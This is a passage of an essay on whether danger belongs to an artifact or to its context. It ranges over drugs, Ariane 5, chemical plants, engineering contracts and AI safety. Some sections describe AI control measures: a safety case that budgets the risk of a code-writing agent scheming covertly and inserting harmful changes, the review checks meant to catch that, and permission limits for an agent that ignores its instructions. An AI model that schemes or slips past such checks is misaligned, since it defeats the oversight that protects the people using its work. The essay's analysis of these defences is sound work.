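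Philosophers would describe a harm profile as a set of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone strikes it. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, defends the principle that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen one fragile glass if anything strikes it. The sorcerer's protection would keep the glass from breaking, but Lewis maintains that it is still fragile, because it is exactly like the unprotected glasses from the same production line.

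On this view, the Therac-20's software was as dangerous as the Therac-25's, but hardware interlocks kept it from harming patients. Anyone who wants to reuse the software should ask how dangerous it is without the interlocks, whereas a patient about to be treated with the Therac-20 has more reason to ask whether the interlocks work.

Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions belong to the object alone. In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some are extrinsic, which means an object can have one while a perfect duplicate in different surroundings lacks it. One of her examples, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Another is a city that is vulnerable to air attack until someone builds a perfect defence system outside it.

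In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) replies that the key keeps its disposition. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, just as an unbroken glass would break if someone struck it. The power to open the door depends on the key's shape and solidity, which have not changed. Park says the same of the city, which would suffer in an attack if the defence system were gone.

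McKitrick and Park can agree on every physical fact about the key, including which locks it fits and whether it opens the door today. They differ over which of these facts to call the key's disposition. Its power to open any lock with this pattern of pins depends on the key alone, while its power to open the front door also depends on which lock is in the door. In a real case, the prime factors of the old E-Certify key became useless to attackers once Netscape stopped trusting that key. By Park's reasoning, the factors never lost their power, since they would work again if browsers trusted the key again.

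That is a coherent way to speak, but it makes dispositions very easy to have. By the same reasoning, any key has the disposition to open the front door, because it would do so if someone fitted a matching lock. Likewise, nearly every artifact has a disposition to harm people under some condition. A regulator who rejected every such artifact would be applying the strict rule again, which approved none of the three sedatives. To do better, the regulator needs to know which conditions actually hold, and Park's definition sets those facts aside.

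Lewis adds that dispositions can come in pairs. A poison has a disposition to kill people, and people have a matching disposition to die from it. He mentions Saul Kripke's invented colour "killer yellow", which instantly kills anyone who sees it because of a quirk in human nerves. One could attribute the danger to the colour, to the nerves or to the two together. Thalidomide's disposition to cause harm is likewise paired with one in the embryo, and studying the drug without knowing about the embryo's disposition would not have revealed the harm.

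### Why nobody can write out the whole profile

If the harm profile belongs to the artifact, an oracle might in principle supply it as the certificate, but the list would be extremely long. If a context has n features that can each take two values, there are 2ⁿ possible contexts. The client profiles in the study of health and financial advice had 14 features. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different clients. Rating one answer to each of the study's 48 questions for every client would take 786,432 ratings per model. Kempermann and colleagues doubt that anyone could test so many combinations of users and situations.

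A formula can sometimes replace a long list of cases, so length alone does not rule out such a property. The formula that links K_d to the share of occupied receptors, for example, covers infinitely many concentrations. This works because chemists know in advance that concentration is the feature that matters and how it affects binding. Nobody has such a formula for everything that could make a sedative dangerous.

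A more serious obstacle is that some of the contexts do not exist yet. A full profile of a drug would cover its use with every other medicine a patient might take, including medicines that nobody has invented. A full profile of the guidance software, written when engineers were building Ariane 4, would have needed to cover the flight path of Ariane 5. The artifact and the laws of nature may already have settled what would happen in those contexts, but no one could look up the answer without first describing the context. A perfect simulator of the physical world would have the same limit, since it could work out results only for contexts that a person or another program had thought to give it.

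Testing an artifact in some contexts does not by itself show whether it is harmful in others. If a regulator has checked an artifact in 100 contexts and 10 others remain, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles of harmful and harmless contexts fit all the results so far. A scientific theory can make some of these profiles much more plausible than others. In thalidomide's case, the theories of the 1950s did not give anyone enough reason to expect that the drug would harm a human embryo.

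Even with a complete profile of the artifact, users would not know whether to go ahead unless they also knew which entry applied to their own situation. Doctors had long known that thalidomide was dangerous in pregnancy when the Brazilian myeloma patient's daughter took her mother's tablets.

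## Are some artifacts dangerous in almost every context?

Some artifacts may be harmful in nearly every context. The nerve agent VX has almost no peaceful use, so a regulator who bans it without considering the context will hardly ever be wrong. If many artifacts are like VX, it matters less in practice that no single verdict can fit every context. Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about the related question of whether a tool can be good or bad in itself, or only its makers and users can.

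### The neutrality debate

The philosopher Joseph Pitt holds that technology is neutral. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this account, the people who design or fire a gun have values, but the gun does not, because it cannot endorse anything. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) describes Pitt's argument that if artifacts contained moral values, people could identify those values by examining the artifacts. Because people cannot do this, Pitt concludes that artifacts contain no moral values.

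Heyndels rejects the second step. A list of a hammer's physical properties leaves out that somebody made it to do a job. Researchers can find out what job an artifact's makers intended, which is sometimes cruel. Some cities, for example, have put spikes on benches to stop homeless people from lying down.

Pitt's view is about moral values, so someone can accept it and still think some artifacts are physically dangerous. They could agree that a leak of VX would kill people in almost any town but put all the blame on whoever made and stored it.

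Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a design can favour some people over others before anyone uses it for its official purpose. His best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, off the parkways and away from a public beach. Heyndels notes that other scholars have disputed this history.

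Even if the story is true, the bridges kept people out only because buses were tall and poor people had no cars. Winner accepts that such designs are flexible, and that a similar structure in another place could have very different effects. He also thinks a design can cause harm that nobody intended. Mechanical tomato harvesters cost more than $50,000 each, so they suited only large farms. After they arrived in California, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the total crop grew. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

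Winner makes a stronger claim about the atom bomb, arguing that any state that owns one, democratic or not, must keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command. He calls this a practical necessity, not a logical one. If he is right, the bomb requires the same kind of organisation whoever owns it, which is close to an artifact-only property. But how much harm the bomb does still depends on whether its owners maintain that control.

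David Morrow, another philosopher, rejects neutrality without relying on what designers intended. He describes an invention as something that reduces the money, time or effort needed to reach a goal. When an option becomes easier or less expensive, more people choose it, even if their preferences haven't changed. According to Morrow, technology would be neutral if it could do harm on balance only when its users had bad motives or acted in ignorance. The thalidomide disaster would fit that description, because the doctors and patients didn't know the danger. Morrow therefore looks for inventions that lead decent, well-informed people to do harm.

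One of his examples is industrial fishing. Suppose ten boats each earn 10 units a year with traditional gear (the figures are invented). A boat with industrial gear earns 3 units more, but it damages the fish stock, which costs each of the ten boats 0.5 units.

- The first owner to switch earns 10 + 3 − 0.5 = 12.5 units.
- If all ten switch, each earns 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 units, less than before.
- An owner who then goes back to the old gear earns only 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 units.

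Each owner does better with the new gear whatever the others do, so they all use it and end up worse off, and none can gain by stopping alone. A defender of neutrality could reply that the owners are greedy, but Morrow answers that we don't normally condemn people for ordinary self-interest. He compares blaming self-interest to blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the vulnerability of human bodies. The debate continues, and Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess the exchange between Morrow and Pitt.

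Morrow's account is probably the most useful of the three for judging a new design, because Morrow asks who will find the artifact attractive and what they will then do. The same question made expected harm hard to estimate for the two sedatives. Even on this account, the danger depends on context. If the boats kept to a catch limit, the same gear would do much less damage.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

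A technology that could destroy civilisation might seem dangerous in any context. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019 that such technologies may lie ahead. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's statement of the hypothesis: if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

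That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom's definition therefore includes the context, since the same capability might not devastate a world with much better policing or one in which nobody wanted to use it.

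Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In reality the first ones cost the United States more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought anyone with the plutonium could easily build a crude bomb. Governments control the supply of plutonium, so Taylor's knowledge was less dangerous than it would be if anyone could buy plutonium.

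Nielsen at first thought physics and the current level of technology settled whether a simple recipe for catastrophe existed. He later decided it also depends on accidental facts about the world. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium, a metal that burns very hot. Someone there who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The same spark would do nothing on a beach on Earth.

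Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how many people are immune to it. Smallpox would spread more easily today than in 1970, because most people born since then have never had the vaccine.

Some of these facts are true almost everywhere and change slowly. For example, nobody can quickly make billions of people immune to a new virus. In practice, people can treat the danger as a property of the virus alone, as long as they remember that a vaccine could reduce it.

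### Inherently safer design

Even when danger depends on context, the best protection may be to change the artifact. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave this idea its best-known slogan, "what you don't have, can't leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he explains that designers usually identify hazards and then add equipment to control them. He recommends instead using less of a hazardous material, replacing it with something safer, using it in a less hazardous form, or removing the dangerous equipment or operation.

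Waterworks can use sulphuric acid to control the acidity of drinking water, but an operator might add too much. Carbon dioxide does the same job, and any excess doesn't dissolve, so it can't make the water too acidic. Kletz contrasts removing a hazard in this way with adding safeguards against it. A material that cannot burn needs neither a water spray nor fireproof insulation. A spray works only if someone or something turns it on. Insulation doesn't need switching on, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back.

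Added safeguards can fail, as they did at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. On August 28, 2008, a vessel exploded there, killing two workers and injuring eight. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) describes a rushed start-up after maintenance. One principal cause was that staff had deliberately overridden an interlock meant to keep a reactive chemical out of the vessel until the vessel was ready.

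According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a tank about 70 feet away held roughly 6.8 tons of methyl isocyanate. The same gas killed more than 3,000 people almost immediately when over 40 tons of it leaked in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A steel shield protected the tank at Institute, but the Chemical Safety Board found that if the vessel had flown in a different direction and struck near the top of the shield, the shield could have hit a pipe and released the gas. The gas monitors in that part of the plant weren't in service at the time.

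A plant in Texas also produces MIC but, according to the National Research Council, uses it up moments later. Because the plant doesn't keep a large stock, it could not have a leak on the scale of Bhopal even if every alarm and interlock failed. In 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut its storage of MIC at Institute by 80%, and in 2011 it decided not to resume production. The Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, had said that there would be no potential for a deadly release once the chemical was gone, though he understood that Bayer was giving it up for business reasons.

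A local court also asked an independent expert, Sam Mannan, to review the plant in 2011. After considering a small leak and deliberate sabotage, Mannan concluded that the probability-based risk was very low. Moure-Eraso was talking about the hazard and Mannan about the risk, so both could have been right.

Removing one hazard can also increase another. The National Research Council found that no alternative process was best in every respect. Bayer's method required a large stock of MIC but produced much less wastewater than some alternatives. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the risk to towns along the route that are less prepared for a leak. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Some hazards can't be removed without losing the benefit. Petrol is useful because it burns, and botulinum toxin is useful because it paralyses muscles.

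### Hazard-based and risk-based rules

Regulators face a similar choice between hazard-based rules, which restrict a substance because of the harm it can cause, and risk-based rules, which also depend on how much of it people are likely to encounter.

The case for hazard-based rules is strongest where nobody can control exposure. Asbestos is fairly safe while it stays sealed inside a wall, but decades later a builder who doesn't know it is there may drill into it and breathe in the fibres. The manufacturer can't warn that builder, and a label on the original packaging won't help. Leaded petrol was even harder to avoid, because everyone near a road breathed the exhaust.

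The main objection is that such rules can ban useful things that do little harm in practice. Glyphosate, a weedkiller used on farms worldwide, prompted a long dispute of this kind. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure. In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency assessed the risk from residues in food and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diets.

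These two conclusions are compatible, but part of the dispute was about the hazard itself. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. IARC and the European agency considered partly different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies and looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while the European agency also used companies' unpublished studies and concentrated on pure glyphosate.

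The disagreement had practical consequences because a hazard-based European Union rule bars pesticide ingredients that the EU classifies as known or presumed human carcinogens, with a narrow exception for negligible exposure. The EU's chemicals agency found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate this way, and in 2023 the EU renewed its approval for ten years. If the agency had agreed with IARC, farmers would probably have lost the weedkiller even if the amounts reaching people were too small to matter.

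A hazard classification can also be a poor guide to the size of a danger. IARC puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco because the evidence that each can cause cancer is strong. But by estimates IARC has cited, tobacco causes about a million cancer deaths a year worldwide, and diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000. A risk-based rule can account for this difference, but it depends on estimates of exposure, which will be wrong if people use the substance in ways nobody expected.

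### The dispute over AI models

People who work on AI safety have had much the same argument about whether to make models safer or to protect people from what others do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil favours the second approach for most kinds of misuse. On disinformation, they cite research finding that true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to make people reluctant to take vaccines. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise accurate news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. They would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output, for example by scanning email for phishing.

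Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however anyone uses it, and these originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They agreed and corrected the essay, but added that a blanket refusal may still be worthwhile in this case, whereas a model that refused to write any emails would be hard to justify.

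O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May that intervening directly on the model is sometimes a sensible way to improve safety. This claim is about where to put safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how to define safety, so both can be right about the same case. For example, whether an intimate image is harmful depends on consent, which is part of the context, but the best safeguard may still be a model that refuses to make one. Similarly, a leak of MIC harms only people near enough to breathe it, but storing less of it may protect them better than adding another alarm.

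A simple calculation shows when blocking an artifact altogether makes sense. Let q be the share of uses that are harmful, h the harm from each of those uses, and b the benefit from each of the others. Blocking every use is better than allowing every use if:

q × h > (1 − q) × b

Suppose one harmful use does enough harm to cancel out the good of 99 harmless uses. Blocking is then better if more than 1% of uses are harmful. Now suppose a safeguard elsewhere, such as an email scanner, stops 90% of the harmful uses without affecting the others. Only a tenth of the harm remains, so blocking is better only if more than about 9% of uses are harmful. The decision to act on the model therefore depends on facts about its users and on what other defences exist, and it may need to change when these change.

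Researchers still disagree about definitions. Kempermann and colleagues' 2025 results on advice support Narayanan and Kapoor, but Li and Zhao (2026) accepted the contextual view only for agents' actions, not for text.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, so their argument applies less directly to a model that pursues harmful goals without being asked. Such a model could be dangerous in many settings, which gives developers a stronger reason to work on the model itself. Even then, the surrounding system matters. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", and argues that this limit makes the app safe however clever the model inside it is.

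That protection would be hard to apply to an oracle that designs molecules, because its answer must contain enough detail for a chemist to make the molecule, and anyone else who obtains the answer gets the same detail.

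## Does it help to state the conditions of safe use?

A designer who can't make an artifact safe in every context can at least state the contexts in which it should be safe. Manufacturers of electronic parts do this in datasheets, where they promise a certain performance as long as the temperature and voltage stay within listed limits. Engineers call a precise version of this idea a *contract*.

### How a contract works

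A contract has two parts, an assumption A about the context and a guarantee G about behaviour. An artifact meets the contract if its behaviour satisfies G in every context that satisfies A. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, write this in terms of sets of possible behaviours:

M ∩ E ⊆ G for every context E ⊆ A

M is the set of behaviours that the artifact allows, E is the set that the context allows, and their overlap is the set that can occur when the artifact is used in that context. If the context doesn't satisfy the assumption A, the contract permits any behaviour. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by replacing the guarantee G with "G, or A is false", which gives an equivalent contract.

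Meeting a contract is an artifact-only property, because the definition covers every context that satisfies A, regardless of where the artifact ends up. For example, the invented sedative that harmed only pregnant patients could have the contract "if the patient is not pregnant, no harm", which would be true of every copy of the molecule. But the doctor would still have to find out whether the patient was pregnant.

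Contracts are most useful when engineers build a system from several parts. Suppose a warehouse robot has a sensor that detects obstacles and a drive unit that controls its speed and brakes.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Speed of at most 12 m/s, clear air | A signal by the time a stationary obstacle is 20 m away |
| Drive unit, speed limit | Nothing | Speed of at most 10 m/s |
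| Drive unit, brakes | A signal at least 15 m from the obstacle, dry floor | A stop before the obstacle |

The figure of 15 metres allows for half a second to react and then braking at 5 m/s²:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

Each part meets an assumption in the other's contract. The drive unit keeps the robot slow enough for the sensor, and the sensor gives 20 metres' notice to the drive unit, which needs only 15. An engineer can therefore drop both assumptions from the contract for the whole robot, which guarantees that the robot will stop before any stationary obstacle if the air is clear and the floor is dry.

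This reasoning depends on the drive unit keeping to the speed limit whatever the sensor does. If it kept to the limit only while it was getting proper signals, the robot could go at 13 m/s and fail to detect an obstacle without either part breaking its contract. The sensor would be moving too fast for its guarantee to apply, and the drive unit would have had no proper signal. Incer and colleagues' software does not combine two parts whose assumptions depend on each other, so an engineer would have to enter the speed limiter as a separate part.

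Contracts also show when one part can replace another. The new part must assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) gives the condition for replacing contract (A′, G′) with contract (A, G):

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

The first part means that the new contract covers every context the old one did, and the second that it allows no behaviour the old one ruled out. Three possible new sensors for the robot illustrate the rule:

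| New sensor | Assumes | Signals at | Can replace the old one anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 15 m/s, clear air or light fog | 25 m | Yes |
| Second | Up to 12 m/s, clear air, daylight | 40 m | No, it needs daylight |
| Third | Up to 12 m/s, clear air | 16 m | No, it gives less notice |

The second sensor could fail on a night shift, but a buyer who looked only at its performance might think it an obvious improvement because it has twice the old one's range. The third would still work in this robot, which needs only 15 metres' notice, but not in every robot that used the old sensor.

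The contract for the whole robot still depends on the floor. If a spill halves its braking to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs 25 metres to stop but has only 20. It hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, even though every part meets its contract. Writing down the assumption about the floor would make the accident easier to explain, but the contract alone would not have prevented it.

### The dispute over Ariane 5

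Software engineers have argued about how much a written assumption would have helped Ariane 5, whose guidance software relied on a limit that held only for Ariane 4's flight path. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". Meyer had designed the programming language Eiffel, which lets programmers write contracts directly into their code. He and Jézéquel proposed that the routine that converted the horizontal bias should have begun with this precondition:

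horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash. A computer could have checked the condition during tests or in flight, though they doubted that the mission's performance limits would have allowed in-flight checks. They put most weight on the people reviewing the software. They argued that any competent team that saw the condition would have checked whether every use of the routine satisfied it, and would have found that Ariane 5's did not.

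Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that this required several steps. Somebody had to write the condition down, although the engineers had thought an excessive value improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise then had to read it, pick it out from many others and compare it with Ariane 5's flight path. The project had deliberately left that path out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier's reviewers would have lacked the figures they needed. Tests would have helped only if they included a realistic flight.

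Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It applied to a routine that converted one integer to another, but the error occurred when the software converted a floating-point number to an integer, so the software would have failed before it reached the check. The precondition also set no lower limit, although a large enough negative number would cause the same failure. Two experts who already knew the cause of the accident had written an incomplete condition, which is good evidence that engineers without that knowledge could do the same.

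Jézéquel answered that he and Meyer had not claimed that contracts were either sufficient or necessary. He wrote on a web page that the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. The same page quotes the computer scientist Robert Dewar, who accepted that clear interfaces are valuable but was not convinced that using Eiffel would have saved the rocket.

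Garlington's criticism shows that "probably" was too strong, but a written condition might still have helped, because each step he describes could have succeeded. He thought that a test of the whole system would have exposed the problem, and such a test also compares the software's limits with the new rocket's flight. Jézéquel and Meyer have a stronger case for saying that nobody should reuse a component without making that comparison, by whatever method.

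Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reached a similar rule from a different diagnosis. He blamed how engineers had recorded the rocket's requirements and environment, and thought it wrong to blame the people who wrote the software. In his view, an existing design can safely solve a new problem if the problem it has already solved is at least as demanding. Ariane 4's flight path was less demanding than Ariane 5's because its horizontal velocity rose more slowly.

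### Designing for an unknown vehicle

Makers of car parts often have to design a part before they know which vehicle will use it. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use often cause costly rework between suppliers and manufacturers. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 deals with this by allowing a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", meaning one not designed for a specific vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* gives guidance on developing these elements, with examples for whole systems, hardware and software.

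The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements that the part will have to meet, then designs and tests the part on that basis. The manufacturer must later confirm that the assumptions hold for the actual vehicle. *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German industry association ZVEI, describes the safety manual that the supplier gives the manufacturer. The manual lists the constraints on using the part and what the manufacturer must do when installing it.

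Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues apply contracts to this process in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Their example is software, reused in two construction machines, that moves a lifting arm to a set position. They separate "strong" contracts, whose assumptions must hold in every setting, from "weak" ones, which describe behaviour needed only in some settings. If a required assumption fails, engineers can change the machine, modify the software or choose another component. They may also discover a missing assumption. For example, one part's timing guarantee might depend on the configuration of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, while a related part's contract doesn't mention the compiler.

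A part can also cause harm without malfunctioning, for instance when low sun makes a pedestrian hard for a camera to detect. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a vehicle's path. In that paper, the supplier records the conditions that can make the software perform badly, and the vehicle maker then has to confirm that the assumptions behind that record fit the finished vehicle.

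Neither standard can ensure that the list of assumptions is complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends that companies argue explicitly that their list is complete, so that an assessor can question their reasoning. The assessor can ask whether the manufacturer has considered where people will use the vehicle, and whether the supplier has considered how its part will fit into the whole. This makes gaps easier to spot, but a confidently written argument may have the same omission as the list.

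For a whole automated vehicle, the stated conditions are called its *operational design domain*, and they include the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which its makers designed it to drive itself. A driverless taxi might operate only in one mapped city and pull over in heavy snow.

Stating the conditions a driving system was designed for does not stop drivers from using it in others. In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system struck a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for roads without cross traffic, and the manual included this information, but the car let drivers use it on other roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

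### Guaranteed safe AI

The robot's contract needs only two assumptions, but an AI system that acts widely in the world would need far more. Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" replaces the list with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to what the AI system does. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of those outcomes, in roughly this form:

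if the world behaves as model W describes, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most p

In this proposal, W serves as the assumption A. A good model would cover combinations of circumstances that nobody had tested, and it can include uncertainty, so it need not be exact. For instance, if W allowed the warehouse robot's braking to be anywhere from 2.5 to 5 m/s², the verifier would reject a speed of 10 m/s but accept 8 m/s, at which the robot stops within 16.8 metres even on the most slippery floor in the model.

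Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols and that its link to the physical world is always approximate. A model of how a new molecule affects a human body would need enormous detail, and someone would then have to measure a particular body's state accurately enough to apply the model. Anyone given a proof about a machine would also have to inspect the machine to know that the proof describes it.

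Leveson had made a more general objection in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. She wrote that formal verification can show only that a formal model of the software is consistent with a formal model of what people want from it, and both models could leave out the same danger. She added that complete mathematical models of complex physical systems don't exist. Simulation has the same weakness, because it tests only the situations its designers thought to include. She concluded that verification would have prevented none of the accidents she had examined.

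Her point about what a proof establishes is right, and it applies to any guarantee that depends on W. Her evidence from accidents is weaker, because a study of accidents leaves out those that verification prevented. For instance, the proofs that Fonseca and colleagues examined seem to have kept bugs out of the protocols, though not out of the code around them.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can accept much of this. They propose to write the model down so that experts can criticise it. An error in a written model is easier to correct than an assumption nobody knew they had made. They also propose to watch for observations that contradict the model while the system is running. If the warehouse robot took longer to slow down than W allowed, a monitor could switch it to a simple backup that stopped it.

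In 2026 the proposal is still being researched. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded it through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier easier to build but doesn't supply the world model. Vyas and Stoev's design checker works because the equations in its five domains are known, but no comparable equations describe a whole patient, let alone everyone who might get hold of a drug.

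### Checks while the artifact is in use

A more direct way to enforce an assumption is to have the artifact check it during use, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 did. A microwave oven has an interlock that stops it when the door opens, so its safety doesn't depend on the owner having read the manual.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp extended this idea to certificates in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013). They considered equipment from different manufacturers that people connect after buying it, such as a tractor and a baler that can control the tractor's speed. Engineers can't examine every pairing in advance, so experts approve a set of conditional guarantees for each machine before sale. When someone connects the machines, their computers exchange information about what each can guarantee and work out which conditions are met. The strongest guarantee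 whose conditions are met then takes effect.

A conditional certificate for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Reading from the floor sensor | Highest certified speed |
|---|---|
| Dry | 10 m/s |
| Wet, but braking of at least 2.5 m/s² | 8 m/s |
| No reliable reading | 0 m/s |

With a floor sensor, the robot could work at full speed on a dry floor instead of always moving slowly in case of a spill. But the certificate would then depend on the sensor being accurate, which replaces an assumption about the context with one about a part of the robot. This is still an improvement if engineers can test the sensor more easily than they can keep every floor dry.

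The artifact also needs a safe response when a condition fails. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Ariane 5's guidance units responded to an error by shutting down, which left the rocket without guidance. People can also override a check, as staff did with the interlock at Bayer's plant in West Virginia.

Similar checks can limit an AI agent's permissions. If a user wants an agent to tidy one folder, the operating system can give it access to that folder alone. An attempt to delete anything elsewhere will then fail, even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. This is stronger protection than asking the agent to stay inside the folder, because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. The agent could still delete the wrong file within the folder, so whoever sets the permissions has to consider what damage they allow.

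### A safety case for AI-written robot code

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) combines several of these methods in a study of an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories, and its chief executive wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The researchers drafted a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

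The main claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. That means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The draft divides this allowance equally between harm with and without human malice, and then divides the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim of its own:

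1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

These figures are targets. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the overall limit or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. Most of the evidence has yet to be gathered. They therefore used the draft to consider whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on safeguards, not whether it should start using the agent.

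RobotCorp first tried to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model. That case included the assumption that oversight designed for human employees would work as well on an AI system. Barrett and colleagues dropped it because they had no measurement that could support or refute it. They replaced it with checks on every code change and a target for how many deliberately harmful changes the checks must catch. They would like AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, as car-part suppliers do, but report that developers don't currently offer these for their most advanced models.

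The claim also applies only to a particular combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company has repeated its tests. The draft also requires the company to keep the agent out of the safety case and review process, and to monitor for breaches. According to the draft, only a policy keeps the agent out so far, so a breach might go unnoticed.

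A harder problem is that the claim covers three months of the agent's work, but the definition of harm covers the whole lifetime of the robots that contain its code. A fault the agent introduces in the second month might injure someone years later. RobotCorp could suspend the agent as soon as it discovered scheming, but the faulty code would still be in robots it had already sold.

Barrett and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They rely partly on checks before the code enters a product and partly on physical limits that the robot's software cannot override. If the company later discovered scheming, it would audit every product containing that agent's work and recall robots if necessary. The company would record any remaining danger as an accepted risk.

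The physical limits are the most durable of these measures because they stay with the robot after the agent is no longer involved. They also protect people from mistakes in the code. But someone has to choose them for an expected use. A force limit that suits trained factory workers might be too high if a later owner put the robot arm in a school workshop. The checks on code have a similar gap, since they can confirm that a change matches an approved requirement but not that the requirement is safe.

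### What molecules and published text cannot check

Unlike a robot, which can have sensors and physical limits, a drug has no built-in means of checking who is taking it, why, or whether a doctor has approved the dose. Its label may state all the right conditions for safe use, but the tablets work the same way without the label.

Chemists can sometimes design a medicine so that its effects depend on how people use it. One treatment for opioid addiction combines buprenorphine, which relieves withdrawal, with naloxone, which blocks the effects of opioids. The body absorbs little naloxone when a patient dissolves the medicine under the tongue as directed. If someone who is dependent on opioids injects the medicine, the naloxone can bring on withdrawal, which discourages this misuse.

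The naloxone's effect depends on how the drug is taken, but no ingredient's effect could depend on the user's purpose. The protection also comes from the mixture rather than from buprenorphine itself, so a chemist who had the structure of buprenorphine could make it without the naloxone.

Published text and code are easier still to separate from their safeguards. A programmer can delete a check from a program's source code, and a reader can copy a recipe without its warnings. A company can stop users from deleting a program's checks by running the program on its own computers, checking each request, and sending users only the results. This would not work for a molecule designed by an oracle, because the result the user receives is the molecule's structure.

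## Can a guarantee hold in every context if it promises less?

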